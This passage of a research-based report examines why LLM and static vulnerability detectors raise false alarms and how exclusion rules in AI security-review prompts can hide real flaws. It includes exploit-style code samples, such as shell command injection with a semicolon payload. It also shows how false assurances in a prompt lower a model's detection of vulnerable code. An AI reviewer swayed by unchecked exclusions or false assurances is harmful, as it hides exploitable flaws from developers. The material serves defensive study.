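- five specialized detectors that combine a language model with a fixed procedure (RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI)
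- two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6
- four static analyzers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and Clang Static Analyzer)

IRIS is a typical specialized detector. A language model labels the project's functions as sources or sinks, CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model re-checks the results. The researchers ran each specialized detector with its original model and again with GPT-5.4.

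The researchers applied the tools to 24 open-source projects or parts of projects in C, C++ and Java, including parts of Linux, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. They used each project to test the tools on one of eight CWE types. Nobody knew in advance which warnings were real, so the researchers had Codex, with access to the code, classify up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, 6,442 in total. They checked 621 of these labels by hand and found that 94 percent were correct.

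Two of the researchers had already spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings to develop a list of causes. Codex then assigned one main cause to each false positive. In a sample of 425, the researchers agreed with 88 percent of its choices. The table gives each cause's share for all tools and for Claude Code alone, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Cause | All tools (5,896) | Claude Code (103) |
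|---|---|---|
| Harmless code taken for a source, sink or other relevant point | 63.3% | 41.7% |
| Context cut off between functions, files or modules | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| Overlooked check, cleaning step or release of a resource | 9.2% | 18.4% |
| Wrong order of execution, including impossible paths | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Path that conditions or values rule out | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Ignored data types or structures | 1.3% | 1.9% |
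| Misunderstood language features | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Departure from the prompt or the CWE definition | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The most common cause of false alarms, accounting for 63 percent of them, is misjudging what a piece of code does. For example, IRIS raised many false alarms because it labelled Java's `Map.put()`, which stores an entry in a table, as a dangerous operation. IRIS with GPT-4 produced almost a third of all the false alarms, and excluding it lowers the share from this cause to 52 percent.

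Claude Code falsely reported a memory leak in Linux because it didn't follow the code far enough. A function called `create_cache` reserves memory and can then fail without releasing it, but its caller detects the failure and starts a cleanup routine, which releases the memory two calls later. In Vim, a model constructed an impossible path by assuming that one run of the program could call two functions with the same name, which belong to versions for different operating systems.

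Only four false positives, three from IRIS and one from Codex, were classified as departures from the prompt or the CWE definition. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers assigned the first cause that applied and considered departures last. A finding that was based on a misreading of the code and also did not meet the CWE definition was counted as a misreading. The list of causes also has no separate category for claims that are true but harmless.

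*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* offers a possible reason why models misjudge harmless code. After training on C and C++ examples, Qwen3-8B flagged 1,147 safe Java programs as vulnerable. When the researchers gave the same trained model each program as a syntax tree, a structured description of the code, 427 of those false alarms disappeared. They conclude that the model had learned to react to function names and familiar phrases. The evidence is weaker for models without this training, because the original Qwen3-8B flagged nearly every safe program when given syntax trees.

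### Whether the problem has shrunk

With 2026 models, the false alarm rate depends heavily on the tool. In the study by Li and colleagues, 9 of Codex's 44 findings were false (20 percent), compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131 (79 percent). Codex's rate was far lower than in Semgrep's review and Claude Code's was only slightly lower, although the two studies differ in languages, flaw types and prompts.

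Codex also helped to grade its own findings, which could have biased the results in its favor. The manual check limits this risk because it covered up to five true and five false positives per tool and project. Codex never exceeded those numbers, so the researchers presumably checked all of its findings. Its higher precision may have come with some loss of recall. In Java code with known flaws, Codex found 64 percent of them and Claude Code found 82 percent, but the two were nearly equal on C and C++ code.

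Even with GPT-5.4, a newer model, between 79 and 100 percent of the specialized detectors' sampled warnings were false. Li and colleagues attribute this to rigid procedures that prevent the model from using its abilities.

Galea Curmi and Wilde report much lower rates. They tested 24 combinations, each a model and the program that runs it, on one TypeScript codebase. Between 5.5 and 34.5 percent of the security findings were false, unresolved or impossible to confirm. However, each model had first re-checked its own findings and discarded those that failed the check, a step that Semgrep's agents did not have. Summed over all runs, this re-check kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and discarded 455 real ones that the model had not reported elsewhere in the same run.

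The same study allows a fairer comparison between two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate fell from 26.3 percent in version 0423 to 5.5 percent in version 0813. The average number of confirmed flaws per run also fell, from 69 to 50, so the newer version may simply have been more cautious about reporting flaws.

Models still struggle to analyze single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15 to 46 percent for leading models on this task and attributes them partly to training data that favors vulnerable examples. Some recent studies also use older models. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false positives from three openly available models, but the best of them, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024.

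Agreement between models can't replace a test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to find objections, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. According to the same paper, the software project curl closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

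Tool developers have responded by validating findings in a separate step. Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) notes that almost all tools combining language models with static analysis now do this. *QASecClaw* (2026) uses the language model only to check a static analyzer's alarms. False alarms have therefore become less of a problem for users of the best of these tools, but a simple prompt without a validation step can still produce mostly false findings.

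### False alarms in generated snippets

Generated code often consists of a fragment or a demonstration, which creates false alarms that are less common in finished applications. Suppose a user asks for a small example of a web page that lists stores, and the generator answers with this code for Flask, a Python framework for web applications:

```python
app = Flask(__name__)
app.secret_key = "change-me"
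MAPS_KEY = "your-api-key-here"

@app.get("/stores")
def stores():
    return find_stores(MAPS_KEY)

if __name__ == "__main__":
    app.run(debug=True)
```

An analyzer could report two passwords or keys in the source code, a missing login check and an enabled debug setting. Whether these findings matter depends on what happens to the code next.

The value of `MAPS_KEY` is a placeholder that no map service will accept, so it is useless to an attacker, and the developer has to replace it before the page works. `change-me` is also a placeholder, but Flask will accept it as the key for signing data that it stores in visitors' browsers, such as who is logged in. If the developer forgets to replace it, the application will run normally and anyone who guesses the value can forge that data.

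The missing login check may not be a flaw, because a list of stores is usually public. Even for a page that needs protection, the surrounding application could check every visitor before it calls the function, and the fragment doesn't show whether it does.

The debug setting helps a developer who runs the example on a laptop, but on a public server, Flask's debugger could let a visitor run code. The last two lines take effect only when someone starts the file directly, and production servers usually load the application in a way that skips them. But a developer might still start the file directly on a public server.

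An analyzer can often settle such questions in a finished project by reading the configuration and the other files, but a benchmark snippet doesn't come with those files. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to judge the code as written or as a careful developer would complete it. The user's request can help them decide. A placeholder like `change-me` is a flaw in an application the user wants to deploy today, but much less of one in a short tutorial. Without a clear rule, a generator that answers with complete demonstrations could appear less secure than one that writes bare functions, because its answers contain more settings to flag.

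### Which false alarms an exclusion can remove

Exclusions work best when they supply a fact that holds wherever they apply. For example, CodeQL reported 6,345 places in the multimedia project GPAC where the program might use a null pointer, which usually causes a crash. According to Li and colleagues, 4,827 of these warnings arose because the project's own functions guarantee a valid pointer, so their callers omit the check. A precedent stating this guarantee could prevent a language model from raising many false alarms of the same kind, as long as the guarantee is true.

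An exclusion suits a true but harmless finding only when the pattern itself makes the finding harmless. Ignoring `your-api-key-here` is safe because no service accepts that value. But an instruction to ignore MD5 would hide its unsafe use in an update checker along with its harmless use for thumbnails, so the analyzer needs context about what each hash is for. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that models also overrate a flaw's severity when they aren't shown other protections around the code.

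A limit on scope is usually enough to remove findings outside the question. The analyzer can follow an instruction to report only SQL injection even if it can't tell how the rest of the application works. Neef and colleagues recommend a specific scope partly because it reduces unrelated findings. A developer may still want to know about the IDOR in the invoice example, so a review gate could send such findings to a separate list instead of discarding them.

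False claims are the hardest to exclude, and they make up most of the false positives that Li and colleagues classified. An instruction to treat checked input as safe does not help if the analyzer overlooks the check in `list_users`. A broader instruction to ignore SQL injection in sort orders would remove the false alarm, but it would also suppress a correct warning if a programmer deleted the check.

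These cases need relevant context or a better analyzer. Context helps to find some flaws. When Li and colleagues gave Codex a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, it found 90 percent of the known memory leaks instead of 68 percent. The effect of context on false alarms is less predictable. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added a map of the calls between functions to an otherwise unchanged prompt, the share of false or unconfirmed findings fell from 6.5 to 5.3 percent for GPT-5.5, but rose from 11.2 to 18.3 percent for Composer-2.5 and from 20.8 to 32.9 percent for the small model Gemma-4-31B. With only two runs per model, part of the difference may be chance.

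## How exclusion instructions are written

Most exclusions are only a sentence or two of ordinary English, so their wording matters. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, lists sixteen kinds of problem that it does not treat as security issues and gives a reason for each. Transfers that never end are on the list because applications that use curl already have to deal with stalled connections. *not a security issue* (2026) describes a scan of curl's code with AI tools that had read the list. One tool crashed curl with a 150,000-line configuration file, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug, "excluded by policy", because an attacker would first have to get someone to run curl with that file.

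According to the post, a general line excluding denial of service would not have helped. Giving the reason for a rule lets a person or a model apply it to cases the list doesn't mention. The post reports less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, but gives no counts.

### Six forms of exclusion

The table shows six common forms. The path rule and the fact about the setting come from AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests*, which documents AWS Security Agent. The other examples come from the prompt for Anthropic's `/security-review` command, as copied in *security reviewer* (ty, 2025).

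| Form | Wording | What the analyzer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole category | Do not report "Denial of Service (DOS) vulnerabilities, even if they allow service disruption" | Whether the finding belongs to the category |
| Category with an exception | Ignore uncleaned input in GitHub workflows unless it is "clearly triggerable via untrusted input" | Whether the exception applies |
| Precedent | "Environment variables and CLI flags are trusted values." | Whether the attack depends on one of these values |
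| File or path rule | `**/*.md` | Nothing, if a program compares the file names |
| Fact about the setting | "The backend is a trusted system and won't return non-standard protocols." | Whether the fact makes this finding harmless |
| Minimum confidence | "Only flag issues where you're >80% confident of actual exploitability" | How sure it is |

Excluding a whole category is simple because the analyzer needs to know very little about the program, but it can leave out serious flaws along with trivial ones. Denial of service includes both a request that slows down an internal report and one that takes a payment system offline, and the wording in the table excludes both.

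An exception helps most when the analyzer can check it. Anthropic's prompt excludes cross-site scripting in components built with the web framework React unless the code uses an unsafe method such as `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which the analyzer can search for by name. Whether untrusted input can "clearly" trigger a flaw is harder to decide, and an analyzer that sees only part of the program may apply the exclusion because it can't determine this.

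A precedent declares something safe, usually with a reason. Environment variables are settings that a program receives from the system that starts it. Anthropic's prompt tells the analyzer to treat them as trusted because attackers generally can't change them in a secure environment. That reason doesn't hold for a hosting service that lets customers set these variables for programs on a shared machine. An analyzer given only the reason might recognize the problem, but the precedent also states that any attack that relies on controlling an environment variable is invalid, and it makes no exception for such cases.

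Path rules are the most predictable, because a program can apply them without a model. For example, the pattern `**/*.md` matches every file in Markdown, a text format common in documentation. But a file's name or label doesn't always show what the file does. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's internal review system, which removes automatically generated files before any model processes them. It keeps database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure, even though the tools that write them often mark them as generated.

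Exclusion instructions can state facts about the setting that the code may not show. Semgrep's customers write such facts as "memories", instructions in ordinary language that a model applies to later findings. In one example from Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026), every route in an application passes through a class called `AuthMiddleware`, which checks login tokens, so findings about missing authentication are false alarms. In the invoice example, this memory would correctly remove a warning that anyone can open the page without logging in. But a customer who has logged in could still read other customers' invoices, and an analyzer that described this flaw as missing authentication might discard that warning too.

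A minimum confidence excludes findings without naming a pattern. The threshold in the table applies to confidence that a flaw is exploitable, so an analyzer could be certain that `find_user` builds its query unsafely and still not report the flaw because it can't tell who controls `name`.

In Semgrep's analysis of thousands of memories, the exclusions that security teams wrote most often concerned code that never runs in production (about 26 percent), protections built into a framework (22 percent), and trusted internal services (10 percent). Semgrep suggests that the most common type of memory also addresses the largest source of repeated false alarms. That is plausible, but the percentages count memories rather than the findings they removed, and one memory about a test directory could remove thousands of findings.

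### Where exclusions act

An exclusion in the analyzer's own prompt applies before the analyzer produces any findings. If the analyzer follows it, the report omits any flaw the exclusion covers. A reader can't tell whether the analyzer found the flaw and suppressed it, missed it, or never looked for it. Researchers could run the analyzer again without the exclusion, but findings vary between runs, so a single comparison couldn't separate the exclusion's effect from chance.

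In a filter pass, the analyzer reports its findings first, and a second model call decides which ones to keep. Both the original finding and the decision can then stay on record. Escape's *AI False Positive Filtering* describes a security tool with such a pass, in which an AI reviewer gives rejected findings the status "False Positive" and explains each decision in writing. Similarly, in Cloudflare's system, a coordinating model collects the findings of up to seven specialized reviewers and drops speculative ones and false positives. It can read the source code if it is unsure.

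A program can also drop findings by a fixed rule, such as a file path or a minimum score. Unlike a model, the rule always treats the same finding the same way. Oneleet's *Ignore rules* describes a security product that keeps findings removed this way visible in a separate list, labeled with the reason. The open-source tool shipsafe combines the two methods. A model marks false positives, and a program keeps them in the report but ignores them when it decides whether the code passes the gate.

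A reviewer can count the findings an exclusion removed only if a filter pass or a program applies the exclusion and the tool saves the findings before filtering them. Suppose an analyzer reports 40 findings, a filter pass removes 24 and a program removes another 6, leaving 10 for the developer. If the tool saved all 40, a reviewer can see which rule removed each of the 30 and check a sample for real flaws. If the same exclusions were in the analyzer's prompt, the developer might see the same 10 findings, but there would be no record of the other 30.

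Some programs act even earlier and keep files from reaching the analyzer. *Security Analyzer Exclusions*, an issue on GitLab's development site, separates these exclusions from those that hide existing findings. A reader can count the skipped files but can't tell how many flaws they contain. Cloudflare's system also skips its dedicated security reviewer for changes of up to ten lines, unless a file's path suggests it is related to security or the change touches more than twenty files. A change that only added `find_user` to a file called `users.py` would go to a general code reviewer instead.

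In the curl scan, the analyzer applied the exclusions itself but still recorded the crash and the reason for excluding it. Such a record is useful, but it may be incomplete because the analyzer selects which findings to list.

### Anthropic's security-review prompt

Anthropic announced the `/security-review` command on August 6, 2025, together with its tool for reviewing pull requests on GitHub. The copy by ty appeared the next day. Anthropic may have changed the wording since, but the developer Oleksii Nikiforov described the same number of exclusions and the same cut-off in a July 2026 analysis on nikiforovall.blog. According to Nikiforov, the GitHub tool performs the same analysis as the command.

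The command works in three steps:

1. A separate model call, or sub-task, examines the repository and looks for vulnerabilities in the pending changes.
2. For each vulnerability it reports, a new sub-task applies the filtering rules and assigns a confidence from 1 to 10. It reads the code but does not run anything.
3. The main model removes every finding with a confidence below 8 and writes the report.

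Nikiforov argues that a model tends to defend findings it has just produced, so it is better to judge them in a fresh call. He reports no measurement of this effect for the command. The design also requires more calls, one for each finding.

The prompt is 10,708 characters long by his count. The filtering rules take up about 47 percent of it, and exclusions elsewhere bring the share about what not to report to just over half. Only about a fifth describes what to look for. He considers this sensible because the model can already recognize SQL injection. He also infers that each exclusion was added because an earlier version produced a bad finding. The list has 18 entries but ends at 17 because two are numbered 16. This fits his account, but it shows only that someone edited the list without renumbering it.

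The filtering rules contain 18 "hard exclusions" and 12 precedents. Four of the hard exclusions and one precedent concern overload or wasted resources, so the prompt repeatedly excludes most attacks on a service's availability. Other entries classify a practice as harmless, such as inserting a user's text into the instructions for an AI system. The two labels only roughly indicate how an entry is written, since some hard exclusions contain exceptions and some precedents give no reason.

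Three entries show how much depends on the stated reason:

- The prompt excludes flaws in outdated third-party libraries because another process manages them. That may be true at Anthropic, but a company without such a process would have no check at all. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, the help page for the command, nevertheless lists known issues in third-party packages among the problems it detects.
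- The prompt describes memory errors as impossible in the programming language Rust. Rust prevents most of them, but programmers can switch off some of its protections in sections marked `unsafe`. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, which describes a newer product, includes misuse of these sections among the flaws that product can find.
- The prompt excludes secrets stored on disk because other processes handle them. The filtering rules repeat the exclusion with a condition, that the secrets are "otherwise secured". Yet the list of flaws to look for includes hard-coded keys and passwords, and source code is also stored on disk.

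An analyzer has to resolve the last conflict by itself, and it may do so differently from one run to the next.

The confidence rules conflict as well. The main instructions require more than 80 percent confidence in exploitability, but the scale for the first sub-task excludes only findings below 0.7. In the filter pass, scores from 7 to 10 mean "high confidence, likely true vulnerability", yet the cut-off removes findings scored 7. If a filter call identifies the SQL injection in `find_user` but can't find the code that calls the function, it might well give the finding a 7, and the developer would never see it. The prompt explicitly tells the model that it is better to miss some theoretical issues than to flood the report with false positives.

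The instructions for the first sub-task incorporate everything above them in the prompt, including the complete filtering rules, so the exclusions apply both there and in the later filter pass. The first step probably drops many unwanted findings without recording them, so the number that the filter removes is only a lower limit on the effect of the exclusions. The final reply must contain only the report, so it doesn't list the findings that the filter removes.

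In the command, the cut-off is a written instruction that the main model has to apply correctly, although Nikiforov presents it as an example of having a program do the arithmetic that decides the outcome. His description better fits Anthropic's separate Claude Security plugin, in which three model calls vote on each finding. One examines whether an attacker can reach the flaw, another its impact and the third the existing defenses. A program counts the votes and requires two out of three. If a call fails and only two votes arrive, the program discards the finding even if both votes were in its favor, but logs the finding's identifier.

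### AWS Security Agent's filtering file

Anthropic's prompt comes with rules for every project, although users can customize the filtering in the GitHub tool. AWS has each team write its own rules in a file called `filtering.md`. A short version could look like this:

```
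## Code Review

### IgnorePatterns

/docs/**

### ContextHints

- Only employees on the company network can reach the service in /admin.
```

The agent applies the two sections at different points. `IgnorePatterns` holds up to 1,000 path rules, and the agent skips every file that matches one, so it produces no findings for those files. `ContextHints` holds up to 20 statements of at most 500 characters each, which the agent uses after its initial analysis to filter out findings that don't matter in this setting. AWS could therefore show developers which findings the hints removed, but its documentation doesn't describe such a list. It is unclear whether a pull request would receive the usual comment "No issues identified" if a hint removed its only finding.

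Some of AWS's sample hints give an analyzer more to check than others. One says that the server generates a web address with a signed token, so server-side request forgery is not possible. The analyzer can compare this with the code. Another says that the company's security team has approved a certain kind of cache. It gives no technical reason, so the analyzer can't tell whether the approval still applies after the code changes.

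The agent reads the file from the repository's main branch, not from the proposed change. If a developer adds insecure code and an exclusion for it in the same pull request, the exclusion doesn't apply to that review. This matters because many AI scanners read whatever policy files they find in a repository, as the curl scan shows.

A stricter design lets a team add checks but not remove them. Anthropic takes this approach in its security guidance plugin, which reviews code while Claude is writing it. Teams can describe their application and add rules, but a rule to ignore a type of vulnerability doesn't suppress findings of that type. This protects against careless exclusions, but it also means a team can't turn off a type of finding that produces false alarms.

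### Exclusions learned from dismissed findings

Some tools create exclusions from developers' decisions about individual findings. Nethermind's *Finding Exclusions* describes how this works in AuditAgent, which checks blockchain programs. A user who excludes a finding selects one of three reasons: it is a false positive, the behavior is intentional, or it is not relevant. The tool then filters similar findings out of later scans of the same repository, although some can return if code changes make them relevant. The excluded finding also stops lowering the project's security score, so a mistaken exclusion immediately makes the project look safer.

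As safeguards, Nethermind still includes every finding in the PDF report and lets users review and delete their exclusions. For doubtful cases, it recommends a thumbs-down button, which reports a bad finding without suppressing similar ones.

According to Anthropic, a finding dismissed in Claude Security will not reappear in future scans, while one that a developer marked as fixed reopens if Claude finds it again. Suppose a team dismisses a missing login check because only employees can reach the service. If the company later opens the service to the public, that reason no longer holds, but the finding could stay hidden. The dismissal reason and an optional note remain on record, so a person could still find the decision. Teams can also enter accepted risks and deployment facts in an editable threat model, which describes what an application has to protect and from whom. Claude uses the threat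 model to decide what to flag.

OpenAI's Codex Security connects feedback to later scans less directly. When a user changes how critical a finding is, the tool can use that feedback to refine the project's threat model, as OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* adds that changes to the threat model alter the context for future scans. A correction to one finding could therefore affect what later scans report, and it would be hard to trace a missing finding back to that correction.

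When a developer dismisses a finding and explains why, Semgrep can suggest a memory, a plain-language instruction based on that dismissal, which an administrator has to approve. Semgrep's *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* reports that memories apply only to specific rules, types of flaw and projects. Their effect still depends largely on how far the wording goes beyond the original case. Semgrep's *Best practices for writing Assistant Memories* recommends replacing "Interpolated value does not involve user input" with a general rule that program constants are not dangerous. This rule is sound because it applies only when the value is a program constant. The same guide gives another example, a memory stating that all findings in a testing repository can be safely ignored, which would hide real passwords as well as false alarms.

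Datadog, which monitors software for other companies, uses a model to check a static analyzer's findings. In *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories*, Maring explains that the model uses past reports of false positives for the same rule as evidence, but still examines each new finding and relies on current evidence if the pattern differs. This is probably safer than automatic suppression, especially when the code has changed, though the model can still give an old mistake too much weight. Maring does not report how often that happens.

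### Four drafts of one exclusion

Hard-coded credentials are passwords or keys written directly into source code. Suppose a team wants to stop findings about the first line of this Python code:

```python
STRIPE_KEY = "sk_test_EXAMPLE"
TOKEN_KEY = os.environ.get("TOKEN_KEY", "dev-only-key")
DB_PASSWORD = "R7vqm2Lx"
REPORTS_PASSWORD = "test123"

def login_token(user_id):
    return jwt.encode({"sub": user_id}, TOKEN_KEY, algorithm="HS256")
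```

The first value is a test key for the payment company Stripe and can't move real money. One of the memories Semgrep quotes lets its scanner ignore keys with this prefix. The database password on the third line is real, and so is `test123`, which opens a reporting server with customer data, although nothing in the code shows this.

The second line, which is easy to overlook, reads a key from an environment variable and uses `dev-only-key` if the variable is missing. The function below uses the key to sign login tokens, which browsers send back to prove who the user is. If the company forgets to set the variable on its public server, the default is as dangerous as `change-me` in the Flask example, because anyone who has seen the source code can sign a token for any user, including an administrator.

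The team's first draft is the shortest:

> Ignore hard-coded credentials.

This exclusion removes the unwanted finding about Stripe, but it also covers the other three values. The analyzer may classify the default as a hard-coded credential because it is a secret key in the source code, and the exclusion applies regardless of what the key does.

In the second draft, the team adds a pattern:

> Ignore hard-coded credentials with a test or placeholder value, such as values that contain "test", "dev" or "example".

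The analyzer can now report the database password, but `dev-only-key` and `test123` match the pattern just as the Stripe key does. The draft is based on the assumption that a value that looks like a test value gives no access to anything important. Semgrep warns against this assumption in its advice on memories. Some organizations' development secrets are harmless and expire quickly, while others' are as powerful as production secrets.

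The third draft makes the exclusion depend on how the program uses the value, and it gives a reason:

> Do not report a hard-coded credential with a test or placeholder value if the program uses it only to log in to a test account at an outside service. Such a value gives an attacker no access to real data. Report any value that the program uses to sign, encrypt or check data, even if it is only a default.

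The default signing key now falls outside the exclusion. Without the draft's last sentence, an analyzer with a precedent that environment variables are trusted might treat the key as safe because it normally comes from the environment. But the draft can still let `test123` through, because an analyzer that has no information about what the reporting server contains may treat the password as belonging to a test account. The draft also leaves no record of what the analyzer excluded.

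The fourth draft keeps this text and adds an instruction for doubtful cases and a required output:

> If the code does not show what the credential gives access to, report it. If this rule covers a credential, list the credential as excluded rather than omitting it. Give its line, its use and the reason for the exclusion, but do not repeat its value.

The required output for the Stripe key could be:

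```json
{"excluded": [{"line": 1,
               "use": "log in to a Stripe test account",
               "reason": "no access to real data"}]}
```

If the analyzer follows each draft exactly, the results are:

| Credential | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe test key | omitted | omitted | omitted | listed as excluded |
| Default signing key | omitted | omitted | reported | reported |
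| Database password | omitted | reported | reported | reported |
| `test123` | omitted | omitted | possibly omitted | reported |

The fourth draft will probably cause more false alarms than the third, because a short piece of code often doesn't show what a password opens. It can also let real flaws through. If an outside company's "test account" contains copies of real customer records, the analyzer could list its password as excluded, and the code would pass a gate that counts only reported findings. Someone who knows the account could catch the mistake only by reading the list. The list will also lack any credential that the analyzer overlooked or left out despite the instruction.

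The team could avoid part of this problem by moving the exclusion out of the analyzer's prompt. The analyzer would report every hard-coded credential it found, a program would set aside the Stripe keys by their prefix, and a filter pass would apply the fourth draft to the rest. The analyzer could still overlook a credential, but the team would have every finding as it was before any exclusion applied.

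## How exclusions hide real vulnerabilities

An exclusion can hide a real flaw even if the analyzer follows it exactly, because the wording often covers more than the harmless cases its author had in mind. The analyzer can also apply an exclusion too broadly or rely on a false statement in it. A general request for fewer false alarms can make it less likely to report anything. One recent benchmark comes close to testing exclusions directly. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that changed other parts of the prompt, so it applies to exclusions only by analogy.

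### A review with and without its exclusions

Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, ran Anthropic's `/security-review` command on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, each of which they had confirmed with a working attack. (SAST, static application security testing, is the industry's name for static analysis.) A finding counted only if it named the right type of flaw and, in most cases, located both the source and the sink to within two lines. With Claude Opus 5, the command found 85 of the 108.

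The command's instructions exclude regular-expression denial of service, in which input chosen by an attacker makes a pattern search run for a very long time. They allow reports of open redirects and prototype pollution only when confidence is extremely high. In an open redirect, a link to a trusted site sends visitors on to an attacker's site. In prototype pollution, an attacker changes properties that many JavaScript objects share.

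With the command, the model found 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities of these three types. With a general audit prompt instead, it found 16. Among 78 vulnerabilities of other types, it found 69 with the command and 71 with the general prompt. Before comparing individual types, the researchers had decided that a gain of at least five in the three restricted types, with little change elsewhere, would be evidence that the policy caused the misses.

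The researchers replaced the whole command, so the comparison doesn't isolate the exclusions, and they ran each version only once per application, about a month apart. But a generally better prompt would probably have improved detection of the other types too. All the researchers work for Snyk, whose static analyzer found 18 of the 20, so the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic could reply that the policy worked as intended, since a team that doesn't care about open redirects loses nothing when the analyzer leaves them out. But these vulnerabilities were exploitable, and a team that hasn't read the policy wouldn't know that the command mostly ignores them.

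Rules outside the prompt can have an even larger effect. DeepSec, another scanner in the study, uses a program to select files before any model reads them. It selected a file from only 56 of the 108 vulnerable paths, which limits what even a perfect model could find. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports similar losses in other harnesses, the programs that run a model and process its answers. Their rules for selecting, parsing and verifying can drop real flaws regardless of the model, usually without any record in the final report. The paper recommends that tools list what they skipped, and that users take a clean report to mean "no finding was produced".

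### Patterns that are safe only in some contexts

Like MD5, a shell command can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Both of these Python functions pass a command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands:

```python
def free_space():
    return subprocess.check_output("df -h", shell=True, text=True)

def folder_size(folder):
    return subprocess.check_output("du -sh " + folder, shell=True, text=True)
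```

The first function always runs the same command, which shows the free disk space, so no input can change what it does. The second adds a folder name to its command. The shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands, so the value `reports; cat settings.py` also prints the application's settings. This is command injection (CWE-78), which works much like the SQL injection in `find_user`.

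The exclusion "Do not report `shell=True`" suppresses a false alarm about the first function, but it also hides a real flaw in the second. "Do not report shell commands built from constants" is better because the analyzer can still report `folder_size` when `folder` comes from a visitor. But the analyzer then has to determine whether a value is constant, which can be difficult.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test programs. The program stores a fixed string and a user's input in the same table under different keys, then retrieves the fixed string and adds it to a command. CodeQL and Semgrep raise a false alarm because they don't track which entry the program retrieves. If a programmer changed one letter of the retrieval key, the user's input would end up in the command, and the exclusion should no longer apply. An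 analyzer that only skims the code could easily treat both versions the same way.

A safer exclusion describes a form of code that is harmless for a technical reason. `folder_size` could pass the command as a list:

```python
subprocess.check_output(["du", "-sh", folder], text=True)
```

This version doesn't use a shell, so a semicolon in the folder's name has no special meaning. A name that begins with a hyphen could still act as an option for `du`, but that is a smaller problem. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a test of such a rule on 848 suspected flaws in skills for AI agents. A program discarded calls in list form and commands that included only system constants. It kept 99.7 percent of the real flaws, which works out to losing one of 315, but the figures imply that it removed only about 18 percent of the false alarms.

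### Exclusions that reach too far

An analyzer may extend an exclusion to flaws that only resemble the ones it covers. Giving the reason for an exclusion helps the analyzer apply it to new cases, as in the curl scan, but can also make a wrong extension look justified. Suppose the prompt excludes shell commands built from constants "because no attacker can change them", and `folder_size` builds its command with a folder name from a settings file. The analyzer might treat the setting as a constant because the program never changes it. But if staff can edit the setting on a web page, anyone with access to that page can run commands on the server.

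In the Snyk experiment, the model found only two more of the other 78 vulnerabilities without the policy, so there is little sign that excluding one type of flaw made it miss other types. The experiment doesn't show whether an exclusion makes a model miss flaws of the same type that it wasn't meant to cover, as in the settings example. A weaker model than Opus 5 might also be more likely to apply exclusions too broadly.

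Excluding one finding can also hide a second flaw in the same code. If visitors control `folder`, they can slow down the server by repeatedly asking for the size of the whole disk, and they can also inject a command. An analyzer could report both problems as a single finding labeled denial of service, and an exclusion for denial of service would then remove the command injection too. The risk is greatest when the output format allows only one type of flaw for each piece of code, as VulnLLM-R's does. A program that discards findings by line number could also remove the command injection, even if the analyzer reported the two problems separately.

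### Assurances that the analyzer does not check

If a precedent or a claim about the setting is false, an analyzer that checks it against the code can still find the flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how often language models make such checks, but with notes from a static analyzer instead of exclusions.

The researchers took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real flaws. Each pair is a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They wrote a static analyzer that lists risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, a note states what the code guarantees and what it doesn't. The models then judged the functions under six conditions that differed only in the notes. The last column shows how many functions in the main set of 187 pairs each condition applied to.

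| Condition | Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | None | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the static analyzer reported | 374 |
| Relevant true notes | Only notes about operations near the repair | 189 |
| Irrelevant true notes | Only concerns about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | An invented claim that the missing check exists | 83 vulnerable |
| False alarm | A claim that a check is missing or gives no protection | 97 repaired |

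One false assurance is that line 12 checks whether a number called `pps_id` is at least zero. Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model can refute the claim by reading it. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before giving a verdict. It also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models some reason to trust the notes.

The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 judgements. With all the true notes in the prompt, accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points for the two configurations tested this way, and that rise could be chance.

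Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. This separates the effect of a false claim from the effect of drawing attention to a line. The table shows the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions passed: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
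| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning (29 and 28 functions) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

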